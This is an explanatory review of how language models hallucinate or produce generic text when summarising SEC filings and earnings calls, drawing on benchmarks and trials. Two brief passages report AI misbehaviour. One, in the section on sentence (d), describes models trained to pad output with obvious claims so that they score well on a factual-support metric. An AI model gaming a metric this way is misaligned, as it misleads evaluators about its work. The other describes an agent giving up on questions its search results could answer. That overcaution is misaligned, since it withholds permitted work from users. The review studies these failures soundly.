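# Hallucination and generic output in language models used for financial analysis: what the evidence shows about grounding

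## What grounding means, and two ways a grounded summary fails

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Banks, investment firms and their software suppliers use them to condense company filings, summarise calls with investors and draft research reports. Without source documents, a model has only what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong about a given company. The usual remedy is grounding, which means giving the model source text and requiring its statements to rest on that text.

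A grounded summary can still fail in two ways. The model may hallucinate, meaning that it produces statements the source does not support. Or the source may support every statement, but the summary tells the reader almost nothing because its sentences would fit any company, or misleads the reader because it drops a qualification that the source includes. Hallucinations are much easier to count than failures of the second kind.

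### The documents

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires most public companies to file an annual report on Form 10-K and a shorter report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of the fiscal year. Both contain financial statements and Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), in which managers explain the results in their own words. According to the SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the annual MD&A covers operating results and liquidity, known trends and uncertainties, material changes from the earlier period, and the accounting judgments that can change the reported figures. In May the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file a semiannual Form 10-S instead of the 10-Q. This was still a proposal in late November, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors,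 and Capital Formation?* (2026).

The other common source is the earnings call, on which executives present the quarter's results and take questions from analysts. Summarisers work from the transcript, which mixes prepared remarks with improvised answers and, unlike a 10-K, has no fixed order of topics.

### How a grounded system works

The simplest grounded system attaches a whole document to the request, but models sometimes go beyond the document even when told not to. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested this kind of system at the bank BNY with an anonymised 10-K and two regulatory texts. They told the model to "Use only the context provided in the document", not to use its training data, and to reply "Not provided in context" wherever the document held no answer. One question in every group of five had no answer in the document. A group about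 the workforce at the end of 2023, for instance, ended by asking how many employees the company had in the Asia-Pacific region at the end of 2025. For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the four models tested, every labelled response to these groups was classed as hallucinated.

Filings are long, and an analyst may want answers from dozens of them, so many systems search the documents before they write. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first cuts the documents into passages. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a system for answering questions about filings, keeps table rows together with their column headings at this stage and tags each passage with its document, section, page and type. The system needs these tags for citations, because it can only cite locations it has recorded.

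The system ranks the passages by how well they match the question and adds the best few to the prompt. For simple questions, FinGround compares words. For harder ones, it compares meanings and searches the tables separately. The model then writes its answer, and the system attaches citations, which in FinGround can point to a specific row and column of a table.

*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the question, the retrieved passages and the tokens so far. The passages shift that distribution but do not erase what the model learned in training, so a fluent sentence can come from the filing, from memory, or from a blend of the two. This includes template injection, in which a model inserts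 stock figures and phrases whatever the input. Retrieval can also fail. If the search misses the paragraph about an acquisition, the model writes about revenue without it, and care in the writing step cannot recover it.

### Claims, verdicts and the hallucination rate

To measure how closely a text keeps to its source, researchers split it into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. *CLATTER* (2025), which presents a method for detecting hallucinations, defines an atomic proposition as one that can be checked as true or false against the document and cannot be divided into smaller factual units with truth values of their own. By that definition, "Revenue rose 4% to $520 million" contains two claims, one about the change and one about the level. Opinions differ on how finely to split a text, and *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) describes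 the definition of an atomic claim as long contentious. It adds that a claim should make sense without its neighbours, which is useful in finance because a checker cannot verify "It rose 4%" without knowing what rose and when.

Each claim then receives one of three verdicts. Guo and colleagues use these:

- supported: the source entails the claim, so that anyone who accepts the source has to accept the claim too;
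- contradicted: the claim conflicts with the source;
- unverifiable: the source holds no relevant evidence either way.

Contradicted and unverifiable claims together make up the unsupported ones, and the hallucination rate is their share of the total:

hallucination rate = (contradicted claims + unverifiable claims) / all claims

Guo and colleagues add up the claims from all answers before calculating the rate, so an answer with twenty claims counts ten times as much as an answer with two. They also use the same prompt to split every system's output into claims, because a system whose text was split into more claims would otherwise get a different rate for the same errors.

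"The source" can also mean either the retrieved passages or the whole filing. A checker who sees only the retrieved passages may call a claim unverifiable when the evidence is three pages later in the same filing. FinGround therefore searches again before it rewrites a claim for which it found no evidence.

### Support is not truth

A verdict of "supported" means only that a document backs the claim, and the document may be wrong. Chief executives and finance chiefs have to certify their companies' reports, but the SEC warns investors that it "does not vouch for the accuracy" of a 10-K or 10-Q. If a company later restates its revenue, a summary that faithfully copied the old figure is still supported by the old filing, but it is false. A claim can also be true but unsupported, as when a model adds a correct fact from memory that appears nowhere in the filing.

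Researchers disagree about whether that second case is a hallucination. Fadeeva and colleagues think it is not. They distinguish faithfulness (the retrieved text entails the claim) from factuality (the claim is true), and argue that only false statements count as hallucinations, since users of a question-answering system mostly need to know whether the answer is right. That seems fair for the questions they tested, such as how solar power generates electricity, but it fits a summary of a filing less well. Readers take the summary as an account of what the company reported, so a true sentence from somewhere else misrepresents the filing even if it does no harm.

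Support is also easier to check than truth. When Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o label claims with the help of web search, its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time, so people had to check the doubtful ones by hand. Checking whether a filing supports a claim requires only the filing. The hallucination rate above therefore measures support, and it isn't directly comparable to rates from studies that measure truth.

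*Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (Kang and Liu, 2023), an early measurement of financial hallucination, belongs to that other kind. Kang and Liu mostly gave the models no documents. They asked the models to expand financial acronyms and stock symbols, explain 160 obscure financial terms, and recall past share prices. GPT-4 got 82.5% of the acronyms right, and about 81% of the facts in its explanations agreed with Wikipedia. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored about 65% on the explanations, and about 90% when given retrieved Wikipedia text. Part of that gain is agreement with the answer key, because the explanations were also scored against Wikipedia. The same Llama model's share prices were off by more than $6,000 on average, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined to give any.

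Kang and Liu marked GPT-4 wrong for expanding "TIF" as "Time in Force" because the expected answer was "Tax Increment Financing", but traders do use "time in force" for how long an order stays open. Newer models have since replaced every model the study tested, and its tasks mostly measured recall, so its results are weak evidence of how a current model handles a 10-K in its prompt.

### Four sentences from an invented filing

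In an invented example, a company reports revenue of $520 million for the year, up 4% from $500 million. In the MD&A, its managers add that an acquisition contributed $30 million, and that without it revenue would have fallen 2%, to $490 million. Elsewhere they write that they remain focused on growth as their markets change. A model receives the filing and writes a four-sentence summary.

| Sentence | Verdict | Counts as unsupported |
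|---|---|---|
| (a) Revenue rose 4% to $520 million. | Supported, qualification missing | No |
| (b) Revenue rose 6%. | Contradicted | Yes |
| (c) Growth came from demand for new products. | Unverifiable | Yes |
| (d) The company continues to focus on growth in a changing market. | Supported, generic | No |

Sentence (b) is wrong, since a 6% rise would have taken revenue to $530 million. But the acquired $30 million is 6% of the earlier $500 million, so a model could arrive at (b) by applying a correct percentage to the wrong quantity. A checker who only looked for a 6% somewhere in the company's figures might miss the error.

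Sentence (c) is the sort of explanation readers expect beside a growth figure, but the filing contains nothing about new products. One could argue for "contradicted", since revenue would have fallen without the acquisition, although the acquired business might itself have sold new products. Both verdicts count as unsupported, so the choice does not affect the rate.

If each sentence counts as one claim, two of the four are unsupported and the hallucination rate is 2/4, or 50%. The rate depends on how claims are defined, even when the summary and its errors stay the same. Under *CLATTER*'s definition, sentence (a) contains two claims, and the rate falls to 2/5, or 40%. The extraction rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) exclude generic opinions and pure summary statements, so (d) would probably be dropped before verification. With (a) left whole,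 the rate would then be 2/3, or 67%.

If a reviewer deletes (b) and (c), the remaining summary, (a) and (d), has a hallucination rate of zero. It is still a bad summary, because it leads the reader to believe that the business grew by 4%, when the part the company already owned a year earlier shrank by 2%.

The law firm DLA Piper (2020), describing the SEC's amended MD&A rule, notes that companies should discuss material changes within a line item even when those changes offset each other. Here, a $30 million revenue gain from the acquisition hides a $10 million decline everywhere else. Sentence (a) is accurate to the dollar, but it combines the two changes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* that summaries can be factually plausible and still lead to a different investment judgment than the full source supports.

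Sentence (d) distorts the measurement in a different way, because every sentence like it lowers the hallucination rate. Adding four more equally harmless and empty sentences to the original summary would cut the rate from 50% (two unsupported claims in four) to 25% (two in eight) without correcting any errors. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect on biographies in *CORE*. They measured the share of claims that a reference supports, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. On this measure, a model that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score. Models that they trained to write obvious or repetitive text scored more than 80% while conveying no substantial knowledge.

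Their remedy is to filter the claims before anyone checks them. They first draw up a list of statements that hold for nearly anything in the domain; for biographies these include that the subject is a person, exists and breathes. Each claim then gets a weight according to how improbable it remains for someone who already knows the list:

weight of a claim = −log P(claim, given the statements on the list)

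A claim that follows from the list has a probability near one and so a weight near zero. The filter keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight, leaving out any claim that another in the set already entails to avoid repetition. For company reports, the list might include statements such as "the company seeks to grow" and "the company faces competition". Sentence (d) would then have almost no weight, and padding a summary with similar sentences would no longer lower its rate. Sentence (a) would easily pass the filter because it is specific and correct, but the summary would still omit the acquisition.

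## Unsupported facts and figures when the source is supplied

An unsupported figure can enter a grounded answer in several ways. The search may miss the right page. The document may be blank, garbled or about another company, and the model may answer anyway. Even with the right table, the model may copy from the wrong column, lose the unit, or copy correctly and then do the wrong calculation. In each case, the answer states the figure confidently. Some of these errors have become much rarer since 2023, while others have been hard to reduce.

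### Missed passages

In 2023, retrieval was the obvious weak point. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) released *FinanceBench*, a set of more than 10,000 questions about company filings. According to *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026), the questions focus on finding information in long documents, numerical reasoning and table analysis. Islam and colleagues checked answers to 150 of the questions by hand and found that GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system either answered incorrectly or declined to answer 81% of them. That result is now out of date, but researchers still use the 150 questions, so they give a rough measure of progress.

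Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, ran them against 84 filings of about 140 pages each. A conventional RAG system, which searches only once, got 24% right, close to the 2023 result. When the researchers skipped the search and gave GPT-5-mini the pages that held the evidence, it got 94% right. Most of the conventional system's errors therefore probably come from the search, and only a few from reading the pages.

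Microsoft researchers tested their own system, which lets the model run the search. The model can reword the query, look for a term inside one document or open a long filing at a chosen line, and it repeats these steps until it has enough to answer. GPT-5-mini scored 92% this way, two points below its score when given the right pages. Each question used about 115,000 tokens, nearly eight times as many as a single search.

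Mafin 2.5, a system from the company Vectify AI, has the highest score, 98.7%, in Wizwand's web ranking *Question Answering on FinanceBench N=150*. GPT-5-mini scored lower even when given the right pages, so a stronger model or a more lenient grader probably accounts for part of the difference. The questions have also been public since 2023, and newer models may have been trained on them. Even so, finding the right page in a single company's filing no longer looks hard for a system that can search more than once.

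Putting the whole filing in the prompt can avoid a separate search, but the model may still make poor use of the right page. *FinSAgent* (2026) gave a strong long-context model the full 10-K for 143 FinanceBench questions, and the model answered 64 (44.8%) fully correctly. The FinSAgent system, which plans its searches, got a higher correctness score from the same graders, 3.32 against 2.98 for the full-document model. The 44.8% is not comparable with Suresh and colleagues' 92% because the grading differed.

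FinanceBench questions mostly concern one company and one filing. Analysts also compare companies or follow one company over several years, and search does much worse on those tasks. For *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft questions on 2,472 filings by 43 companies. Two models filtered the drafts and people reviewed those that passed, leaving 7,500 questions. A third ask about a detail in one passage, a third compare companies, and a third track one company over time. The researchers tested models with the right passages supplied and then with five passages that a search picked. The table gives the share of fully correct answers, using the best search method for each type of question.

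| Question type | Human experts | GPT-5, right passages supplied | GPT-5, passages from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in one passage | 92.4% | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Comparison of companies | 82.7% | 43.6% | 10.8% |
| One company over several years | 85.9% | 43.5% | 18.8% |

The last two columns are not perfectly comparable, because GPT-5 could also search the web when it had the right passages. The search test also used only 500 questions of each type, leaving out those that needed more than five passages. More importantly, "correct" is a strict standard here, because an answer that omits a key point counts only as partial. With the right passages supplied, 15% of GPT-5's answers to detail questions contained a factual error, and 41% were sound but incomplete. Factual errors appeared in 29% of its answers to comparison questions and 24% of its answers to questions spanning several years.

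Those error shares are the closest measure in Fin-RATE of how often answers are unsupported, and they rise when the search fails. On detail questions, GPT-5's share rose from 15% to 40%. Some of these errors may be refusals, since the graders had no separate label for a model that correctly reports missing evidence.

Fin-RATE also suggests some reasons the searches fail. Keyword search works well when the question contains a year or an exact accounting term, and it found evidence from the right year in 94% of multi-year cases, against 75% for search by meaning. Search by meaning works better when two companies describe the same thing in different words, but it found evidence on several companies for only 24% of comparison questions. Combining the two methods, a common recommendation, made things worse. Their top results barely overlapped, so merging the two lists mostly diluted both. The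 share of comparison questions for which none of the needed passages came back reached 75%.

When a search fails, a model can report insufficient evidence instead of making a false statement. In *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), a system had to trace what had gone wrong in financial records and choose among 16 classes. The search returned 40 records per case but found only 29 of the 2,706 records that the cases required. The model reported insufficient evidence in 428 of 439 cases. The test explicitly allowed this answer, which probably helped.

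Models can also be too cautious. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents for 500 specific company figures. When Claude Opus 4.5 could use only web search, which returned snippets rather than full pages, it gave up on 55% of the questions, often when the results already contained relevant information.

### Blank, damaged and irrelevant documents

Even when the user supplies the document, the upload can fail, the scan can be poor or the file can be the wrong one. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) introduces FailSafeQA, a test built around these problems. It pairs 220 excerpts from 10-Ks, most of them longer than 16,000 tokens, with a question about each. The researchers altered the questions by misspelling them, cutting them down to search-engine shorthand, or rewording them without financial terms. They altered the documents by removing them, swapping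 them for unrelated ones, or adding the character errors that scanning produces. A model should still answer when the question is clumsy or the scan is poor, but decline when the document is missing or irrelevant.

A language model graded every answer from 1 to 6, and 4 or more was a pass. Robustness is the share of questions that a model passes in all five answerable versions, including the original. Context grounding is the share of cases without a usable document in which the model properly declines to answer. The table shows five of the 24 models.

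| Model | Robustness | Declines, unrelated document | Declines, no document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Palmyra-Fin-128k | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The model that answered most reliably, o3-mini, also failed to decline properly in 41% of the cases where it had nothing to answer from. Kamble and colleagues therefore combine robustness (R) and context grounding (G) into one score:

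compliance = (1 + β²) × R × G / (β² × G + R)

Kamble and colleagues set β to 0.5, which gives more weight to declining well than to answering well. For o3-mini, R is 0.90 and G is 0.59, so the score is 0.63. Palmyra-Fin scores highest, at 0.81, but its first place deserves some caution because it is a product of Writer, where Kamble and colleagues work, and the test relies on a single model as grader. The general pattern, that models answer well but decline badly, does not depend on which model ranks first.

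Damaged text lowered pass rates less than missing text did. GPT-4o passed as often with simulated scanning errors as without them, while o3-mini fell from 0.98 to 0.90. Small models declined more, with Phi-3-mini dropping from 0.86 to 0.69. Rewording the question without financial terms also lowered most models' scores by a few points, though perhaps not always because the model was at fault. One example changes "What is the primary reason for the revenue increase in 2017?" to "Why did the company make more money in 2017?", which a careful analyst might take to be a question about profit.

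As Kamble and colleagues point out, software can catch an empty upload before any model sees it, so the column for unrelated documents matters more in practice. Models invented far more when asked to write something, such as a blog post, than when asked a question. On requests without a usable document, o3-mini scored 0.63 for questions and 0.27 for writing tasks. Writing tasks made up only 17% of the test, or fewer than 40 requests, but the gap appears in every model tested. Kamble and colleagues suggest extracting the facts with questions first and writing the text afterwards, which seems sensible for research reports too.

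All of these models date from early 2025 or before. The broadest comparison of newer ones is *HALC-Bench*, by an industry analyst (Dilmegani, 2026). It uses 14 earnings-call transcripts and 204 claims about metrics that the calls never mention, such as a carbon-emissions figure for the software company DocuSign. Each transcript was placed in a very long prompt, up to a million tokens for some models, among documents that often discussed similar metrics for other companies. The only correct answer was "not mentioned", which GPT-5.5 gave 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% and GPT-5.4-mini 33.3%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it searched the text as a file, while the others had to read it in the prompt.

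A model could lose the point without inventing a figure, by answering "no" (rejecting the claim as false) when it should have reported that the call did not cover the subject. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 81.4% therefore does not mean that it invented a figure in the other 18.6% of cases. Dilmegani treats such a "no" as fabricated evidence, because it implies that the transcript gives another value. That may be right for some answers, but a user who asked whether DocuSign had reported 8,700 tonnes and was told "no" would not have been given a false number.

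*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested the same ability in ten small open models that run on one consumer graphics card, asking each 1,000 questions about recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs. Each question came with three pages from a filing, and for 125 of them the requested figure was on none of the pages. The models correctly answered "not found" to between 77.6% and 100% of these unanswerable questions. Nemotron-Nano-9B scored 100%, but it got only 42.3% of the answerable questions right. Across the ten models, 73 of the 1,250 answers to unanswerable questions contained an invented figure that passed Nandula's automatic checks.

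The best recent models now rarely claim to have found a metric that the document lacks, while cheaper and smaller ones still do so fairly often. Models can differ widely even on a single question. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) let models search the web and asked for the gross margin of a Qualcomm chip line, which the company does not disclose. It reports that, after comparable searches, Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the figure was not available, DeepSeek V4 Flash estimated a range of 40% to 55% and explained its estimate, and Qwen 3.6 Plus gave 52.3% and cited a blog post.

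### The right table and the wrong figure

Suppose the search has worked and the document is clean. The invented company from the previous section now also reports gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what it sold. The last row of the table is not in the filing, so a reader has to calculate it by dividing gross profit by revenue.

| Invented example (in thousands of dollars) | Current year | Prior year |
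|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 520,000 | 500,000 |
| Gross profit | 208,000 | 210,000 |
| Gross margin, calculated | 40% | 42% |

A model that copies 520,000 from a filing but misses the words "in thousands" will report revenue of $520,000 instead of $520 million, even though every digit matches the filing. An analyst who knows the company would spot the error at once, but a program that collects figures from hundreds of filings might not.

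A model can also take gross profit from the first column and revenue from the second, and calculate 208,000 / 500,000 = 41.6% instead of the correct 208,000 / 520,000 = 40%. The wrong figure looks plausible because it lies between the two true margins, the division is correct and both inputs are in the table. Compared with the prior year's 42%, it shows a fall of 0.4 percentage points instead of two, so the reader concludes that profitability barely moved.

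In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make mistakes with tables. They took sentences from the MD&A sections of 10-Ks that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024, masked one number at a time, and asked models to restore it. The models could see the report's tables, the sentence introducing each table, and the sentences on either side of the gap. The company's original number served as the answer key, so nobody needed to write one. The scoring accepts equivalent forms, such as $1,230 million and $1.23 billion.

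The test is only fair if the tables determine the missing number. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each number was recoverable, and kept the 2,406 that all three judged recoverable. On these, Claude Sonnet 4 got 95.6% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. Llama 3.3 70B got 37.0%. The three models that chose the questions also took the top three places, but choosing them probably did not help much. On a smaller set of 300 figures that financial experts had judged recoverable, the same three models scored 93.0%, 95.0% and 89.7%. The selection may well have removed the hardest cases, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

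Much of Llama's poor result came from scale errors, such as giving "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting only these errors would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Nandula's results suggest that the scale of figures is still the main weakness of small models in 2026. Each answer had to include a page number and a word-for-word quotation containing the figure, and a program checked that the quotation was on the page and contained the figure. Nandula judged whether answers were right using the machine-readable tags that companies attach to the numbers in their filings. Of 10,000 answers from the ten models, 944 gave a wrong value for an answerable question and still passed every check. In 57% of these, the digits were right but the scale or unit was wrong. Another 30% came from the correct line but the wrong period or column, and 13% concerned the wrong item.

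One of them came from Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate of the ten models. Asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 30, 2025, it quoted the correct line, which contains four numbers, but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145, which was one column over. Some of the scale errors occurred because 30 of the questions used pages that never state the unit. But leaving those questions out lowers the share of scale and unit errors only from 57% to 54%, so most of these errors occurred when the page did state the unit.

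The models got 79% of current-period figures in a filing's main financial statements right, but only 46% of figures for business segments and 41% of figures in running text. Letting models reason at length before answering reduced wrong answers that passed the checks from 112 to 56 per 1,000 for gpt-oss-20b, and from 110 to 61 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. It also produced between 8 and 67 times as much text.

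Large models also take figures from the wrong column, and how the request is framed seems to matter. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) tested Gemini on the yearly growth in companies' net assets, which requires the figure from the same date a year earlier. When asked for this measure alone, Gemini fetched the right earlier report every time. When asked to fill in a table with several measures, it used a figure from an adjacent column, such as the opening balance, and reported −3.25% for one company where the true figure was −4.22%. A system that does well on single questions may therefore do worse when an analyst has it fill in a whole comparison table.

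A system can use the wrong period even when it has no table to misread. Kim and Huang also gave their agents direct access to a financial database, and Claude Opus 4.5 then answered 90.8% of the questions correctly. Of its 46 errors, 29 concerned the period. The database labels a fiscal year by the year in which it starts, so the twelve months to March 2023 count as 2022, but the model looked under 2023. Kim and Huang, who work for Daloopa, which runs the database, attribute this to undocumented labels and think better documentation would fix most of it. That is plausible, but filings present the same problem. If a company's year ends in January or June, its "fourth quarter" does not match the calendar, and a model that compares it with a company on calendar years has to notice the difference.

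### Calculations

The 41.6% margin is a period error, although it comes out of a division. Jiang and colleagues separate the two in Fin-RATE's classification of errors, which has 13 types in four groups:

- retrieval: the evidence is missing, ranked too low, or buried among distracting passages;
- generation: the model fabricates something, contradicts itself, infers too much, or fails to combine pieces of evidence;
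- finance: the precision, the unit or scale, the time period or the calculation is wrong;
- comprehension: the model misunderstands the question, or loses track of a long context.

They would classify 41.6% as a "time mismatch". They use "calculation error" for cases where the model had the correct values but applied the wrong formula or arithmetic. In questions that follow a company over several years, time mismatches made up 5% of the errors and invented trends 8%. Misunderstanding the question accounted for 35%, typically because the model summarised each year separately when the question asked for a trend. The counts are generous because three language models looked for errors, and the list included every type that any of them named.

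Fin-R1, the best of the models specialised in finance, got 57.5% of Fin-RATE's detail questions fully correct, more than any other model, but only 3.3% of the questions comparing companies. Jiang and colleagues suspect that specialised training on single documents teaches models to fill gaps with familiar financial patterns, which can also produce fabricated figures.

Zhang and colleagues sorted their masked figures by the work needed to recover them. GPT-4.1 got 91.1% right when it only had to look up a number, and 77.8% when it had to combine two different measures, as in calculating a gross margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96.3% of the two-measure figures right. For calculations with three or more measures, scores range from zero to 90%, but there are only ten such figures, so each one changes a score by ten points.

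One of their examples shows how models can fail at a harder calculation. A property fund had bought a 90% interest in a venture, which then bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. The masked number was the fund's payment for its interest. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. The arithmetic is right, but it ignores the mortgage. A table elsewhere in the report gave one investor's share of the debt, $7.2 million, and that investor's stake, 18.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the debt share by the stake to get a total debt of about $39.7 million, then subtracted this from the price to leave $22.4 million. It took 90% of that and got $20.2 million, the figure in the report.

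Arithmetic errors have become rare, at least where the model can run code. In *FinDeepIndicator*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to calculate financial ratios and other indicators using data they had to find on the open web. The best agent got about 40% of the final answers right. The researchers examined 300 failures, 100 from each of three agents, and recorded the first error in each. Arithmetic accounted for 2.7% of these errors, and wrong formulas, such as using a closing balance where the definition calls for an average, accounted for 8.6%. The other 87.7% were data errors, in which the agent retrieved the wrong number, missed a necessary one, used the wrong time window or converted units incorrectly.

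Recording only the first error hides any arithmetic mistake that followed a bad lookup. But Yang and colleagues also tested models with the formula and data supplied, and accuracy on company ratios and economic statistics then generally exceeded 80% and was often close to 100%. Accuracy stayed much lower for indicators based on price histories, such as volatility measures, which take many steps to calculate. Given the right inputs, a current model can usually calculate the ratios that fill most company reports.

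Language models have not improved as much at choosing inputs. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had agents build financial models in spreadsheets and analysed every attempt that ended in a wrong calculation. For the 12 strongest agents, all Claude and GPT models, 85% of these faulty attempts came from misreading the task or from poor professional judgment, and 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For eight agents based on other models, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building mistakes but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment.

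In one question from that test, agents had to find how much cash came in or went out through share capital and additional paid-in capital over the period. The correct answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents reported 933.6 million, which is the balance. Since the balance is a real total for the same item, a reviewer could trace it to the accounts and still miss the mistake.

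## Generic statements and stock phrases

The invented summary ended with sentence (d), "The company continues to focus on growth in a changing market." Generic sentences like this one have at least three causes. The filing may itself be boilerplate, meaning standard wording that could appear in any company's report. The request may not specify what the reader cares about. Or training may have left the model with stock phrases that it writes whatever the input contains. In the worst cases those phrases include figures, which makes the generic text false as well.

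### Boilerplate in the filing

Most 10-Ks include a list of risk factors describing what could go wrong. Companies have reasons to keep the list general, since a broad warning covers more of the things that might happen and a precise one may tell competitors something useful. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) found in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* that companies with more to lose from revealing information to competitors wrote less specific risk factors. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council asked companies in 2011 to disclose the risks particular to them, and in 2019 it reported that boilerplate was still a problem.

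A model that faithfully summarises boilerplate produces more boilerplate. If a filing includes a warning that the company operates in a highly competitive market, the supported summary is that the company faces competition. Stricter grounding doesn't help here, because the source contains nothing more specific, and it can even make the summary less informative. The model's training data might identify the rival that took the company's largest customer, but a model instructed to use only the filing has to leave that out. A better system could drop the passage, or compare it with last year's filing and keep only what changed, but a plain request for a summary doesn't include either instruction.

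Investors seem to react to specific details. Hope, Hu and Lu found that share prices moved more in response to a 10-K when its risk factors were more specific, and that analysts were better able to assess the company's risk. This is a correlation, and a company may write more specifically because it has real news to report. The study controlled for many other differences between companies, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

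### Requests that leave out what matters

The prompt "Summarise this 10-K" doesn't specify a reader or a purpose. A lender wants to know which debts fall due and when, while a shareholder wants to know whether the growth will last. A model writing for both is likely to choose sentences that would suit anyone. For the invented filing, this prompt could easily return (a) and (d). Asking "How much of the revenue growth came from acquisitions?" would lead the model to the $30 million of acquired revenue, which exceeds the $20 million increase, but only someone who already suspected an acquisition would ask that.

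In early 2024, Amazon Web Services ran a five-week trial of AI summaries for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reproduces a news account of the design. Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, summarized five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, although an ASIC official later spoke of about 50. The prompt asked for a summary that focused on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page references and context. ASIC staff wrote summaries from the same instructions, according to *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI* (Johnson, 2024).

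Five ASIC employees then marked the summaries without knowing that a model had written some of them. *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (Information Age, 2024) reported that the human summaries earned 61 of 75 points (81%) and the model's earned 35 (47%). Three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial, so the blinding was imperfect.

Graham Jefferson, ASIC's digital and transformation lead, told a Senate committee that the AI summaries were "quite generic" and lost the nuance in how submissions referred to ASIC, according to FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*. Joe Longo, ASIC's chair, called them bland but not misleading. His description was too favorable, because the assessors had also found errors, such as a summary that presented legal professional privilege as a conflict-of-interest issue.

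Most of the assessors' comments were about which points the summaries included, though. An interest.co.nz article on the trial lists many of these comments. One summary opened with a submission's minor recommendation on government procurement. Another missed its submission's central point. One assessor expected 11 key points in a summary and did not find that level of detail. Another called a summary "wordy and pointless" because it only repeated the submission.

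It is hard to tell how much the prompt was to blame. The trial report, as quoted in Going Concern's *AI Sucks at Making Regulators’ Jobs Easier, For Now*, concluded that "generic" prompting without specific directions gave worse output than targeted prompting. ASIC added that the testers had spent only one week optimising the model and its prompts. But the prompt told the model to look for mentions of ASIC, and it still missed much of the commentary about ASIC in one submission, including material under the heading "corporate regulator". ASIC's staff would know that this heading refers to them. They also know which comments their colleagues will want to act on, and a few lines of instructions probably can't convey that.

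The scores are now dated. They come from one model tested on a handful of documents, and AWS noted that several promising models came out during the trial. Later tests used stronger models, although their designs differ from ASIC's.

Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, 2025) gave randomly chosen staff at the Central Bank of Ireland a tool built on GPT-4o, then had them and a control group answer questions about insurers' solvency reports. Two people graded each answer without knowing who had used the tool. Staff with the tool scored 2.21 on average against 1.89 without it, a gain of 17%, and reported taking 33 minutes instead of 50. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds and earlier scores reduced the gain from 0.32 to 0.23 points. Staff with the tool did well when the answer was in one section of the report, and less well when a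 good answer required information from throughout it.

In that trial, the questions spelled out what to look for and a person wrote the final answer, so it is weak evidence about open-ended summaries. The result still fits the idea that models are better at finding what someone has asked for than at deciding which scattered facts belong together.

In *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025), two professionals with experience in financial reporting compared summaries by GPT-4o and a locally run model, 20 from each, with the human-written ones used in practice. They found the AI wording professional and close to the style of finance experts, but they saw limits in accuracy and regarded the text as a starting point for manual editing. Two raters can give only an impression, but it is believable that models match the tone of financial writing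 more easily than they achieve accuracy.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent comparison, contains no financial texts. It compares human summaries of novels, scientific papers, news stories, video presentations and EU legislation with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. Raters saw one human summary and five model summaries of each source in random order. They ranked the human summary above a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and the type of text. The human summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. A rater asked only for an overall preference might therefore prefer a smoother summary that contains less information.

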